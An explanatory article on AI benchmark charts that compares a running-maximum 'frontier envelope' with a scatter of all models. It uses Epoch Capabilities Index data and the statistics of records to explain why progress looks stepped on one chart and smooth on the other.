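# The best score to date and the scatter of all models: why AI benchmark progress looks stepped or smooth

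## Two ways to draw the same benchmark results

Researchers, companies and journalists track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A progress chart plots AI models' scores against their release dates, and there are two common ways to draw one. The first shows only the best score to date, as a line that stays flat for weeks or months and then jumps. The second shows every model as a dot, and the dots form a cloud that drifts upwards without obvious jumps. Both charts use the same data, but a reader could reasonably conclude from the first that AI advances in bursts and from the second that it advances steadily.

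### Scores, dates and the frontier

On most benchmarks, the score is the share of tasks a model gets right. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions on which random guessing earns about 25%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results and runs some of the tests itself, puts most models through GPQA Diamond 16 times and averages the results. The average still depends on the test conditions. Anthropic reported a score of 65% for the October 2024 version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch suspects a difference in settings, but the exact cause is hard to identify because people who publish scores often leave out the prompt they used. The model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15%, worse than guessing, because its answers did not follow the required format. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement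 Science* argues more broadly that average accuracy reveals little about why a model succeeds or where it fails.

Each result is dated by the model's release, not by when the test took place. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* defines this as the model's "publication, announcement, or release date". A score can therefore have a date earlier than the test itself. Epoch AI lists a score of 1% for GPT-4 on a mock mathematics exam from 2024 and 2025, and dates it 14 March 2023. Using test dates would be worse, because they depend mostly on how busy the testers are. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), laboratories report most top scores themselves, and independent checks follow weeks to months after release. On a chart that used test dates, a model that led the field at release might appear later than stronger rivals and never show up as a leader.

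Release dates are also imprecise. Under its guide, Epoch enters the 15th when it knows only the month, and 1 July when it knows only the year. Falcon-40B is dated 15 March 2023 in one of Epoch's tables and 25 May 2023 in another. A ten-week difference hardly matters to a trend over several years, but it can change which of two models appears to have come first. Models that a company uses only in-house get no release date, so the leading edge on these charts includes only public models.

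People call that leading edge the frontier, but they use the word in two senses. Epoch AI counts a model as a frontier model if, when it came out, it ranked in the top ten by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the frontier as the models with the best score at the time of their release. The second sense suits a chart of scores. By that definition, a frontier laboratory is a company whose new models score at or near the top when they come out. Three such companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) made every model that Epoch AI marks as state of the art between March 2023 and August 2026.

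### One scale from many benchmarks

A benchmark can no longer distinguish between leading models once they all score close to 100%, which Epoch AI finds tends to happen within one to three years. It also cannot distinguish between weak models that all score near 0%. A chart that covers a longer period needs several benchmarks on one scale, which the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is designed to provide.

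The index gives each model one number for its ability, C, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them with a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope sets how fast the expected score rises with ability around that level. Epoch estimates abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the full table of scores, using models tested on several benchmarks to place those benchmarks on a common scale. The raw scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

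Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show how this works. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the reasoning test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. So if one model gets 59% on WeirdML and another gets 72% on ARC-AGI, the results indicate the same ability, even though the models were never tested on the same benchmark. How large an improvement looks on a single-benchmark chart also depends partly on the benchmark's slope. Going from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI takes about 13 ECI points. By the same formula, those 13 points would move a model only from about 37% to 63% on WeirdML.

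Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive whether a model starts from 100 or 140. The calculation doesn't use a model's release date, size or developer. The formula has no built-in assumption that progress is sudden or steady, so the index is a fair test case for whether progress looks stepped or smooth.

It does assume that one number can stand for everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues say this is untrue and that they assume it for simplicity. They found, for instance, that several Claude models scored higher than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Across benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions still accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

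The index currently covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, with no model from before 2023. To be included, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% after an adjustment for guessing. Epoch also gives priority to leading releases from the main laboratories, so weaker models are probably underrepresented. If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, Epoch uses only the highest, so each dot on an ECI chart is already based on best results. Each dot is also an estimate, with a 90% interval that is usually several points wide, and it can shift when Epoch refits the index.

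The other scale that often appears in these debates is the time horizon, used by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an AI agent should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures on more than a hundred software tasks and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Its first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. According to Epoch AI, when ECI began, a gain of five points appeared to match roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A straight line on an ECI chart would then be a steepening curve on a chart in hours.

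### The envelope and the scatter

Suppose that model i came out on date tᵢ with score sᵢ. The frontier envelope is the running maximum, the highest score of any model out by date t:

M(t) = max { sᵢ : tᵢ ≤ t }

The pooled scatter is the set of points (tᵢ, sᵢ), one for each model. A model is a record if it scores strictly higher than every earlier release. The step is the amount by which it beats the previous record, and the wait is the time since that record.

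Here are eight invented models on an ECI-like scale.

| Model | Release | Score | M(t) after release | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January, year 1 | 120 | 120 | first model |
| B | March, year 1 | 116 | 120 | none |
| C | June, year 1 | 128 | 128 | 8 |
| D | August, year 1 | 122 | 128 | none |
| E | October, year 1 | 126 | 128 | none |
| F | January, year 2 | 130 | 130 | 2 |
| G | April, year 2 | 128 | 130 | none |
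| H | July, year 2 | 136 | 136 | 6 |

The fourth column, drawn as a line, gives a staircase:

```
136 |                                    H--
134 |                                    |
132 |                                    |
130 |                        F-----------+
128 |          C-------------+
126 |          |
124 |          |
122 |          |
120 |A---------+
118 |
116 |
    +---------------------------------------
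     Jan, year 1             Jan, year 2
```

The third column, drawn as dots, gives a rising cloud:

```
136 |                                    H
134 |
132 |
130 |                        F
128 |          C                   G
126 |                  E
124 |
122 |              D
120 |A
118 |
116 |    B
    +---------------------------------------
     Jan, year 1             Jan, year 2
```

Half of the models (B, D, E and G) don't appear in the staircase, and each could have had any score up to the line without changing it. You can therefore draw the staircase from the scatter, but not the reverse. The staircase is also flat for seven months, from June to January, so there seems to be no progress in that time. The scatter shows two models from those months, D and E, and E scored four points higher than D.

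A line through all eight dots rises by 10.4 points a year. A line through the four records alone rises by 9.7 points a year and sits about two points higher. The two rates are close in this example, but they may differ more in others, and published rates are often based on only one of the two sets of points. For instance, Epoch AI reports a rate of 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, which is the slope of a line through record-setting models.

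Converting the eight scores into hours, or into anything else that kept their order, would leave A, C, F and H as the records, with the same waits of five, seven and six months between them. But it could completely change the sizes of the steps. On a scale that stretched out the range between 128 and 130, F would be the big breakthrough and C an ordinary improvement.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts both pictures on one chart. The paper gathers scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and, for five of the benchmarks, plots the running maximum in bold markers over faded markers for all the individual models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, about 30 of the 39 models have a score, but the running maximum has only 7 points. Krakauer fits growth curves to the running maximum alone, and the shape of a curve is hard to establish from 7 points. An S-curve that levels off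 at 94% fit the MMLU data better than a straight line, but only by about one unit of AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes complexity. Statisticians usually consider a gap that small too weak to favor either curve.

Krakauer also writes that frontier performance on every major benchmark increased monotonically between 2020 and 2025, meaning that it never went down. But the envelope is a running maximum, so it cannot go down. Even if every new model had been worse than the one before, the envelope would have stayed flat. The size of the rise does depend on the models, and the faded dots show it too.

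The other noticeable features of each picture need the same sorting into those that come from AI progress and those that come from the way of drawing it. Model H is a good example of the difficulty. On the staircase, it is a jump of six points after half a year without a record, three times the size of the step before it. In the scatter, it lies two points above the trend line, closer to it than B, C, D or G.

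## Why the record of the best score is a staircase

Model H's six-point jump doesn't require a sudden advance. If a laboratory's ability to build models improves steadily by 12 points a year, and each release scores as high as the laboratory can manage at the time, then releasing a model every six months will raise its best score in six-point jumps, with flat stretches in between. Monthly releases would make the jumps one point each, even though the laboratory's ability improves at the same steady rate.

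### Why the envelope never slopes

Between two releases, the set of available models stays the same, so the envelope M(t) does too. On a release day the set gains one model, with some score s, and the envelope changes by

change in M = max(0, s − M before the release)

The best score to date rises only when a new model beats it, and it then rises by the whole difference at once. It would rise gradually only if new models came out continually, each slightly better than the last.

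A flat stretch therefore means that nobody released a better model, though laboratories may have been improving theirs the whole time. In the six-monthly example, the day before each release, the laboratory can build a model that scores almost six points higher than its best public one. On average, the staircase is three points below the score the laboratory could reach.

### The average step

Take any part of a staircase that starts at one record and ends at a later one, with K steps in between. The steps add up to the total rise, R, and the waits add up to the total time, T. So

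mean step = R / K = (R / T) × (T / K) = average rate × mean wait

The best score among the invented models A to H rose by 16 points in 18 months, in three steps. Multiplying the average rate of 10.7 points a year by the mean wait of half a year gives a mean step of 5.3 points.

At a given rate of progress, the average step is large if records are rare and small if they are frequent, whatever caused the rise. The average step size is therefore not evidence of bursts. That evidence would have to come from something else, such as how unequal the steps are or when the large ones occur.

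### The records in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The steps and waits below are calculated from the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's September 2026 dataset. They cover every record on the ECI from GPT-4, which Epoch considers the first real frontier model in the data, to Claude Fable 5.

| Record | Developer | Release date | ECI | Step | Wait (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 126.19 | start | start |
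| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.51 | 0.32 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 127.61 | 1.10 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 1.19 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | 1.20 | 38 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | 6.64 | 84 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | 104 |
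| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 16 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 56 |
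| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 47 |

Epoch's own file marks 23 models as state of the art, five more than the table does. It keeps separate records for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all others. For example, GPT-4.5 set a record for non-reasoning models in February 2025 with a score of 137.63, but o1, a reasoning model, had already scored five points higher.

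The 17 records after GPT-4 raised the best score by 36.3 points in 1,183 days. That is 11.2 points a year, with a mean wait of 70 days between records and a mean step of 2.1 points. (Epoch's higher trend rate of 14 points a year leaves out the slow period before September 2024.) But few steps were close to the mean. Four were smaller than one point, and the two largest, from o1-mini and o1, accounted for 35% of the rise. The other 15 steps averaged 1.6 points.

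The waits vary even more. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, almost 30% of the period, and the next record was only a third of a point higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro held it for 16 days, and the next record was 2.4 points higher. The identity describes averages, so a long wait doesn't guarantee a large step.

The first and last parts of the table show that the size of the steps can understate how much progress has sped up. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the envelope rose by 3.0 points a year, with a mean wait of 116 days between records. From o1 to Claude Fable 5, it rose by 13.4 points a year, with a mean wait of 49 days. The rate increased about four and a half times, but the average step only roughly doubled, from 0.95 to 1.8 points, because records came more than twice as often.

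The list also depends on small differences in scores and dates. In a separate analysis of how long each model had led, based on an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI also counted 17 leaders after GPT-4, with a median lead of about seven weeks. But the 17th was GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.29 in that version, against 161.00 for Claude Fable 5. The same analysis lists o1's lead as 98 days, which implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 25 March 2025, six days earlier than in the September dataset. The later date extends o1's lead to 104 days, making o1 the only model after GPT-4 to have led for at least 100 days.

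Rounding scores can remove a record. If scores were rounded to whole points, GPT-5 Pro would only tie with GPT-5 at 150, and Claude Fable 5 would only tie with GPT-5.5 Pro at 162. The rise of 36 points would then consist of 15 steps, averaging 2.4 points. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) describes the same problem in temperature data from American weather stations, which recorded whole degrees Fahrenheit. The rounding changed the number of record temperatures enough that it could, in principle, have hidden an effect of global warming.

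### Records without any progress

Some records would occur even if models never improved, because scores vary and a new score will sometimes be the highest so far by chance. The expected number of records is easy to calculate and doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed.

Suppose that every new model's score is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that exact ties never happen. After n releases, one of the n models has the highest score. Nothing but the order of release distinguishes them, so each is equally likely to be the best. The chance that the best one is also the newest is therefore 1/n. As Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, sets out, adding up these chances gives the expected number of records:

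1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

The first model automatically sets a record, the second has a one in two chance of setting one, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. Ten releases should produce about three records, a hundred about five, and a thousand between seven and eight. Each tenfold increase in releases adds only about 2.3 records.

The ECI dataset has about 206 models, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. If models had not improved, the expected number of records would be six, including GPT-4, with a standard deviation of about two by Krug's formula. The actual number was 18. The comparison is rough because successive models from one company are hardly independent draws, but the gap is about six standard deviations. This is good evidence of real improvement, and it relies only on the order of the scores.

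Suppose there is no progress and release number n sets a record. The record survives until release N if the best of all N models is among the first n, which has a probability of n/N. A record set by the 50th model thus has an even chance of surviving until the 100th and a one in ten chance of surviving until the 500th. The probability falls so slowly as N grows that the mean wait for the next record is infinite. Krug concludes that the timing of records is predictable only in hindsight, because one can use the latest record to work out roughly when the previous one should have occurred, but the wait for the next has no finite average.

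### Records under a steady trend

A simple way to add progress is to let the average score rise by the same amount with every release. This is the linear drift model, in which the nth score is

Xₙ = Yₙ + cn

Yₙ is the random part, drawn from the same distribution each time, and c is the improvement per release. The statisticians Ballerini and Resnick introduced the model in the 1980s to explain records in sport. According to Krug, an earlier model had explained the records by growth in the number of athletes, but that number grew too slowly to account for how often Olympic records fell.

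Ballerini and Resnick proved that with a positive drift, the chance that a new model sets a record settles at a constant above zero, as long as the random part of the scores has a finite mean. This happens because old scores fall too far behind. If the drift is c points per release, a model from 100 releases ago would need enough luck to make up for 100c points of later progress. In practice, a new model competes only with fairly recent ones, and the number of those stops growing.

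The constant is usually hard to calculate, but there is an exact formula if the random part follows a Gumbel distribution. This is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, and it often describes the largest of many random values. Its width, b, measures how much scores scatter around the trend. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, derive the chance that the nth entry is a record. In effect, an entry from i releases ago counts as only a fraction, e^(−ci/b), of a full rival. With q = e^(−c/b), the chance is one divided by the total number of rivals, including the new entry itself:

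chance of a record = 1 / (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹) = (1 − q) / (1 − qⁿ)

Without drift, q is 1, every earlier entry counts in full, and the chance is 1/n as before. With drift, qⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the chance settles at

1 − q = 1 − e^(−c/b)

On the ECI, 17 of the roughly 205 releases after GPT-4 set a record, or about one in 12. The formula gives that rate if c is 9% of b. So each release needs to be only slightly better than the last, on average, for records to continue at that rate. The table compares this small drift with no drift.

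| Release number | Chance of a record, no drift | Chance of a record, small drift | Expected records so far, no drift | Expected records so far, small drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 14% | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1% | 8.3% | 5.2 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.5 | 86 |

After ten releases, the two cases are almost indistinguishable. After 1,000, the small drift has produced more than ten times as many records.

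### Steady progress, irregular steps

Records come at irregular intervals even when every release has the same chance of setting one. With the Gumbel distribution, whether one release sets a record has no effect on whether the next one does. If the chance of a record is one in 12, the mean wait is 12 releases, but 8% of waits last for a single release and 12% last for more than 24. With most other distributions, records do affect each other. Franke and colleagues found in simulations that a record tends to make another one less likely straight afterwards, which spaces records a little more evenly. For distributions in which extreme values are common, Wergen reports that a record makes another one more likely instead.

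The sizes of the steps are irregular too. In the drift model, the average rate is c points per release, and the mean wait is 1/(1 − e^(−c/b)) releases. Multiplying them gives

mean step = c / (1 − e^(−c/b))

When the drift is small, the mean step is close to b, whatever the exact value of c. If b is 2 points, a drift of 0.1 points per release gives a mean step of 2.05 points, and a drift of 0.2 gives 2.10. Doubling the drift hardly changes the mean step but reduces the mean wait from about 20 releases to about 10. Because the size of the steps depends mainly on how widely the scores scatter, slow progress can produce steps that look large next to the trend.

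Individual steps also vary around that mean. When the drift is small, their sizes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so about 63% should be smaller than the mean and about 5% should be more than three times as large. On the ECI, 10 of the 17 steps (59%) are smaller than the mean, and one (6%), o1-mini, is more than three times as large. The match is close, but 17 steps are too few for a proper test of the model. The comparison also ignores the order of the steps. The two largest came back to back, which is relevant to whether they were a break in the trend.

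GPT-4's long lead fits less well. Another 54 models in the dataset came out before Claude 3 Opus overtook it. If each model had a one in 12 chance of setting a record, fewer than 1% of waits would last that long. One explanation is that many of the 54 were small models, such as Falcon-7B and Mistral 7B, that had no realistic chance of beating GPT-4, so counting them makes the wait look more unusual than it was. Slower progress at the frontier may also have contributed, since the next few records barely beat GPT-4's score.

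### The flat summer of 2026 and the jumps after it

Another 20 models in the September dataset came out after Claude Fable 5, the last of them by 13 August 2026, and none beat its record of 162.48. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 161.06 on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 161.59 on 24 July. A chart of the best score would have been flat for those two months, although two companies had released models within 1.5 points of the record.

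If each release has a one in 12 chance of setting a record, 18% of waits between records would include at least 20 releases without one. So a pause of this length is fairly common under steady progress and was not by itself a sign that progress had slowed. Like the estimate for GPT-4, this one is rough because several of the 20 releases were small or cheap models.

The next records were much higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169 for the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, five months after the release of Claude Fable 5. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the other model at the top of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra would add another step only if it scored strictly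 higher than Fable 5.2.

On these figures, GPT-6 Astra's step was about 6.5 points, assuming no other record came between it and Claude Fable 5, and Fable 5.2's was about 5. Counting both raises the mean step since GPT-4 from 2.1 to 2.5 points. However, the scores come from different versions of the index. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 161.00 to 162.48 between two versions, although the model had not changed. A shift of about 1.5 points could turn a 6.5-point step into one of 5 or 8 points, and it could create or erase a step as small as Fable 5's own, which was 0.77 points.

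Rescoring the index can't fully explain GPT-6 Astra's jump. OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and needed about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes. These results compare the two models directly on one benchmark, but they can't be converted into ECI points. GPT-5.6 Sol also never appeared on the staircase, because it fell 1.4 points short of the record when it came out.

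### Fitting a curve to a staircase

The ECI staircase includes 18 of about 206 models (9%) up to Claude Fable 5. Staircases for single benchmarks usually have fewer points.

Krakauer fitted a straight line and two S-curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, to each of the five benchmark envelopes. The logistic curve is symmetrical, while the Gompertz curve rises quickly and then levels off more slowly. The table gives the AIC of each fit, where lower is better. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, MATH of competition problems, and HumanEval of programming tasks.

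| Benchmark | Points | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line | Preferred by AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | Logistic |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | Straight line |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | Straight line |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | Gompertz |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | Logistic |

Each of the three shapes fits best on at least one benchmark, but most of the margins are narrow. On MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, all three fits are within 2.3 units of each other. Only two results are clear by the usual standards. A straight line fits MATH best, and an S-curve fits GPQA Diamond best, with the logistic and Gompertz curves almost tied.

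Even those standards are lenient toward the S-curves, which have four adjustable numbers while a straight line has two. With only seven points, an S-curve can closely fit chance variation in the data. Statisticians often use a corrected version of AIC for small samples. With seven points, the correction adds at least 17 units more to an S-curve's AIC than to a straight line's. This would reverse the results for MMLU, where the logistic curve leads by only 1.1, and for HumanEval. The straight line would then have the better AIC on four of the five benchmarks, and the result for GPQA Diamond would depend on whether the size of the random error counts as another adjustable number.

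Scores can't keep rising in a straight line on a scale that ends at 100%, so when a line fits best, it means only that there are too few records to locate the bend. The S-curves have a similar problem, since the preferred one for HumanEval levels off at 104%, which no model can score. Krakauer warns that the small sample makes statistical conclusions provisional. Results from more models would help only if some of them were records.

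## Why a plot of all models looks smooth

A scatter plot of all models hides most of the steps in the best score to date. Each record-setting model is still plotted, but it is one point among many with a wide range of scores. Models from laboratories that catch up with the leader also fill in the space around its jump.

### Crowded dots on a tall axis

Epoch AI's September 2026 dataset has 230 models, released between 24 February 2023 and 13 August 2026. On average, a new model was released every five and a half days and a new record was set every 70 days. The longest gap was 43 days between releases and 352 days between records, so the scatter of all models has no long flat stretches.

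Models released around the same time also have a wide range of scores. The nine models in the dataset from February 2026 scored between 143.97 and 156.22. One of them, GPT-5.3 Codex, beat the previous record by 1.15 points, but a step that small is hard to notice among dots spread over 12 points.

The scatter's longer vertical axis makes the steps look even smaller. A staircase that starts with GPT-4 covers about 36 points. The scatter covers 108 because it includes stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, a small 2023 model that scored 54.33. If both charts are the same height, o1-mini's record step of 6.64 points takes up 18% of the staircase chart's height and 6% of the scatter's.

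### A straight line hides steps

People often draw a trend line through the scatter, and the reader's eye follows it. A straight line looks smooth even when the data rise in steps, and it can fit such data very well.

Suppose that scores stay at 0 for a year, jump to 1 overnight and stay there for another year. The best-fitting straight line climbs steadily from −0.25 to 1.25 over the two years. It accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores, although they changed only once. For a staircase with K levels of equal length and equal height, the share is

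share of variation explained = 1 − 1/K²

The ECI staircase from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 has 18 levels. If its steps were equal, a straight line would explain 99.7% of the variation. The real steps are unequal, so a line fits them less well. Even a close fit would show only that the steps were small compared with the total rise, not that progress was gradual.

### How one laboratory's jump becomes a ramp

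Crowded points, a tall axis and a fitted line would make almost any data look smoother. A plot of all models also looks smooth because, when one company pulls ahead, others usually reach the same level on different dates over the following months.

OpenAI's first reasoning models are the clearest case in the ECI data. The company's best score rose from 129.05 in August 2024 to 136.64 with o1-mini in September and 142.67 with o1 on 17 December. Other companies then made similar jumps. DeepSeek went from 133.12 with DeepSeek-V3 to 139.72 with DeepSeek-R1, released 25 days later. Anthropic went from 134.29 in October 2024 to 141.80 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Google's first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, beat its earlier models by only one point, but Gemini 2.5 Pro added another 8.4 in March. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 141.49, also in the gap below o1.

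Each company's history has a step of roughly seven or eight points, but the steps fall between September and March. In a plot that pools the companies, they blend into a slope. If a new method adds J points to a model's score, and a share F(t) of new models use it by date t, then

average gain across new models at date t = J × F(t)

A new method raises a single model's score suddenly, but the average rises only as fast as the method spreads. If the method adds seven points and spreads evenly to all models over seven months, the average rises by one point a month.

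Slower companies extended the ramp much further. The table shows when each developer other than OpenAI first beat o1's score.

| Developer | First model above 142.67 | Release date | Days after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 104 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 156 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 204 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 220 |
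| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 286 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 324 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | 370 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.5 | 12 February 2026 | 422 |
| Meta AI | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 477 |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4 June 2026 | 534 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 15 July 2026 | 575 |

After Google passed o1, another developer did so about every seven weeks. Mistral had not passed it by August 2026, though its best model came within 0.2 points.

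The dates alone don't prove imitation. Any fixed score becomes easier to reach as computing power grows and methods improve, so a company that passed o1 in 2026 might have done so without copying anything. MiniMax and Thinking Machines had no earlier models in the dataset. The case for imitation is stronger in the first few months. Epoch AI classes only seven models released up to February 2025 as reasoning models. Four are OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini, o1 and o3-mini, and the others are DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three other companies had therefore released models using the same general approach within ten weeks of o1's release. The effect on the scatter is the same whether they copied the approach or were already working on it.

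### What the cloud measures

The scatter of all models also measures something different from the best score to date. Its middle tracks the typical release, though only among models in the dataset. On the ECI, the typical release improved faster than the best score.

| Year | Models | Median ECI | Middle half of releases | Best score by end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 104.4 | 93.9 to 113.0 | 126.2 |
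| 2024 | 62 | 122.5 | 114.3 to 128.8 | 142.7 |
| 2025 | 60 | 142.1 | 137.6 to 146.0 | 155.1 |
| 2026, to 13 August | 58 | 152.1 | 147.8 to 156.2 | 162.5 |

The median rose by 47.7 points between 2023 and 2026, and the record rose by 36.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. These periods differ slightly, because the median's runs from the middle release of 2023, in mid-July, to the middle release of 2026, in late April. Between those dates the record rose by 35.5 points, or 12.7 points a year, while the median rose by 17.1 points a year.

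The scatter of scores also narrowed. The middle half of releases spanned 19 points in 2023 and 8.4 points in 2026. The weakest model of 2025 scored 127.7, which would have been a record in 2023.

Ordinary models appear to be catching up with the best ones partly because of a composition effect, meaning that the kinds of models in the dataset changed. Model names give a rough indication of this change, because developers often include a model's size, counted in parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. In 2023, 25 of the 50 models had names that gave a size of 14 billion parameters or less. In 2024, 18 of 62 did, and in 2025 and 2026 none did.

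Without those 25 small models, the 2023 median would be 113.0 instead of 104.4, and the median's rise to 2026 would be 39.2 points. That is only 3.7 points more than the record's rise over the same time, so the small models account for about two thirds of the difference between the two rises.

The result is similar when we compare the same companies over time. The median for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rose by 37.7 points, from 118.2 in 2023 to 155.9 in 2026, and the median for everyone else rose by 49.5 points. Those three companies made 43% of the models in 2026, up from 22% in 2023, but if their share had stayed at 22%, the average score in 2026 would have been only about one point lower.

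Developers kept releasing small models, but few of these now count as the leading releases that Epoch favors. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested about 2,400 openly available models released from April 2024 to March 2026. Many were adapted from a much smaller number of base models. The middle of a scatter plot of those models would be very different from the middle of the ECI's.

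Their results also show that small models improved greatly, so the rise of the median isn't just an illusion. They estimated the score that only one in fifty models with 13 billion parameters would beat. On the hardest level of MATH, it rose from about 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. The ECI data can't show how much of that improvement the median should include, because the data include no small models from 2026 to compare with those from 2023.

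### Percentage scores squeeze the cloud

On a single benchmark, the cloud can narrow even if the models' abilities remain just as far apart. The ECI's logistic formula shows how. If p is the expected score and α is the benchmark's slope, one extra point of ability raises the score by approximately

α × p × (1 − p)

A given difference in ECI changes the score most around 50% and has almost no effect near 0% or 100%. On ARC-AGI, for example, a model with an ECI of 145.4 should score 50%, and one with an ECI five points higher should score 74%. If both models had an ECI 15 points higher, they should score 95.9% and 98.5%, a difference of less than three percentage points instead of 24.

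Epoch AI's results on GPQA Diamond show this slowdown near the top of the scale. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o1 in December, the score rose from 49% to about 76% while the ECI rose by 14 points, or about two percentage points per ECI point. From Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to GPT-5 in August, the score rose from 84% to 85% while the ECI rose by more than five points. Chance errors of a few percentage points could explain some of the difference between these rates, but the ceiling is the more likely reason for most of it.

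Weak models' scores also cluster, because guessing alone gives about 25%. Llama 2-70B, Llama 3-8B and Gemma 2 9B scored 26%, 26% and 27% on GPQA Diamond, so they look almost equally capable on the percentage chart. Their ECI scores were 113.6, 116.3 and 119.5, a range of about six points.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured bunching at the top of 60 benchmarks. They divided the gap between the first and fifth models by the gap's estimated standard error, the typical size of its chance error, and called the result R. Their saturation index is

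S = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five models are tied and close to 0 if they are far apart. It was at least 0.7, which counts as high saturation in the paper, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. An index of 0.7 means the gap is about 0.6 standard errors.

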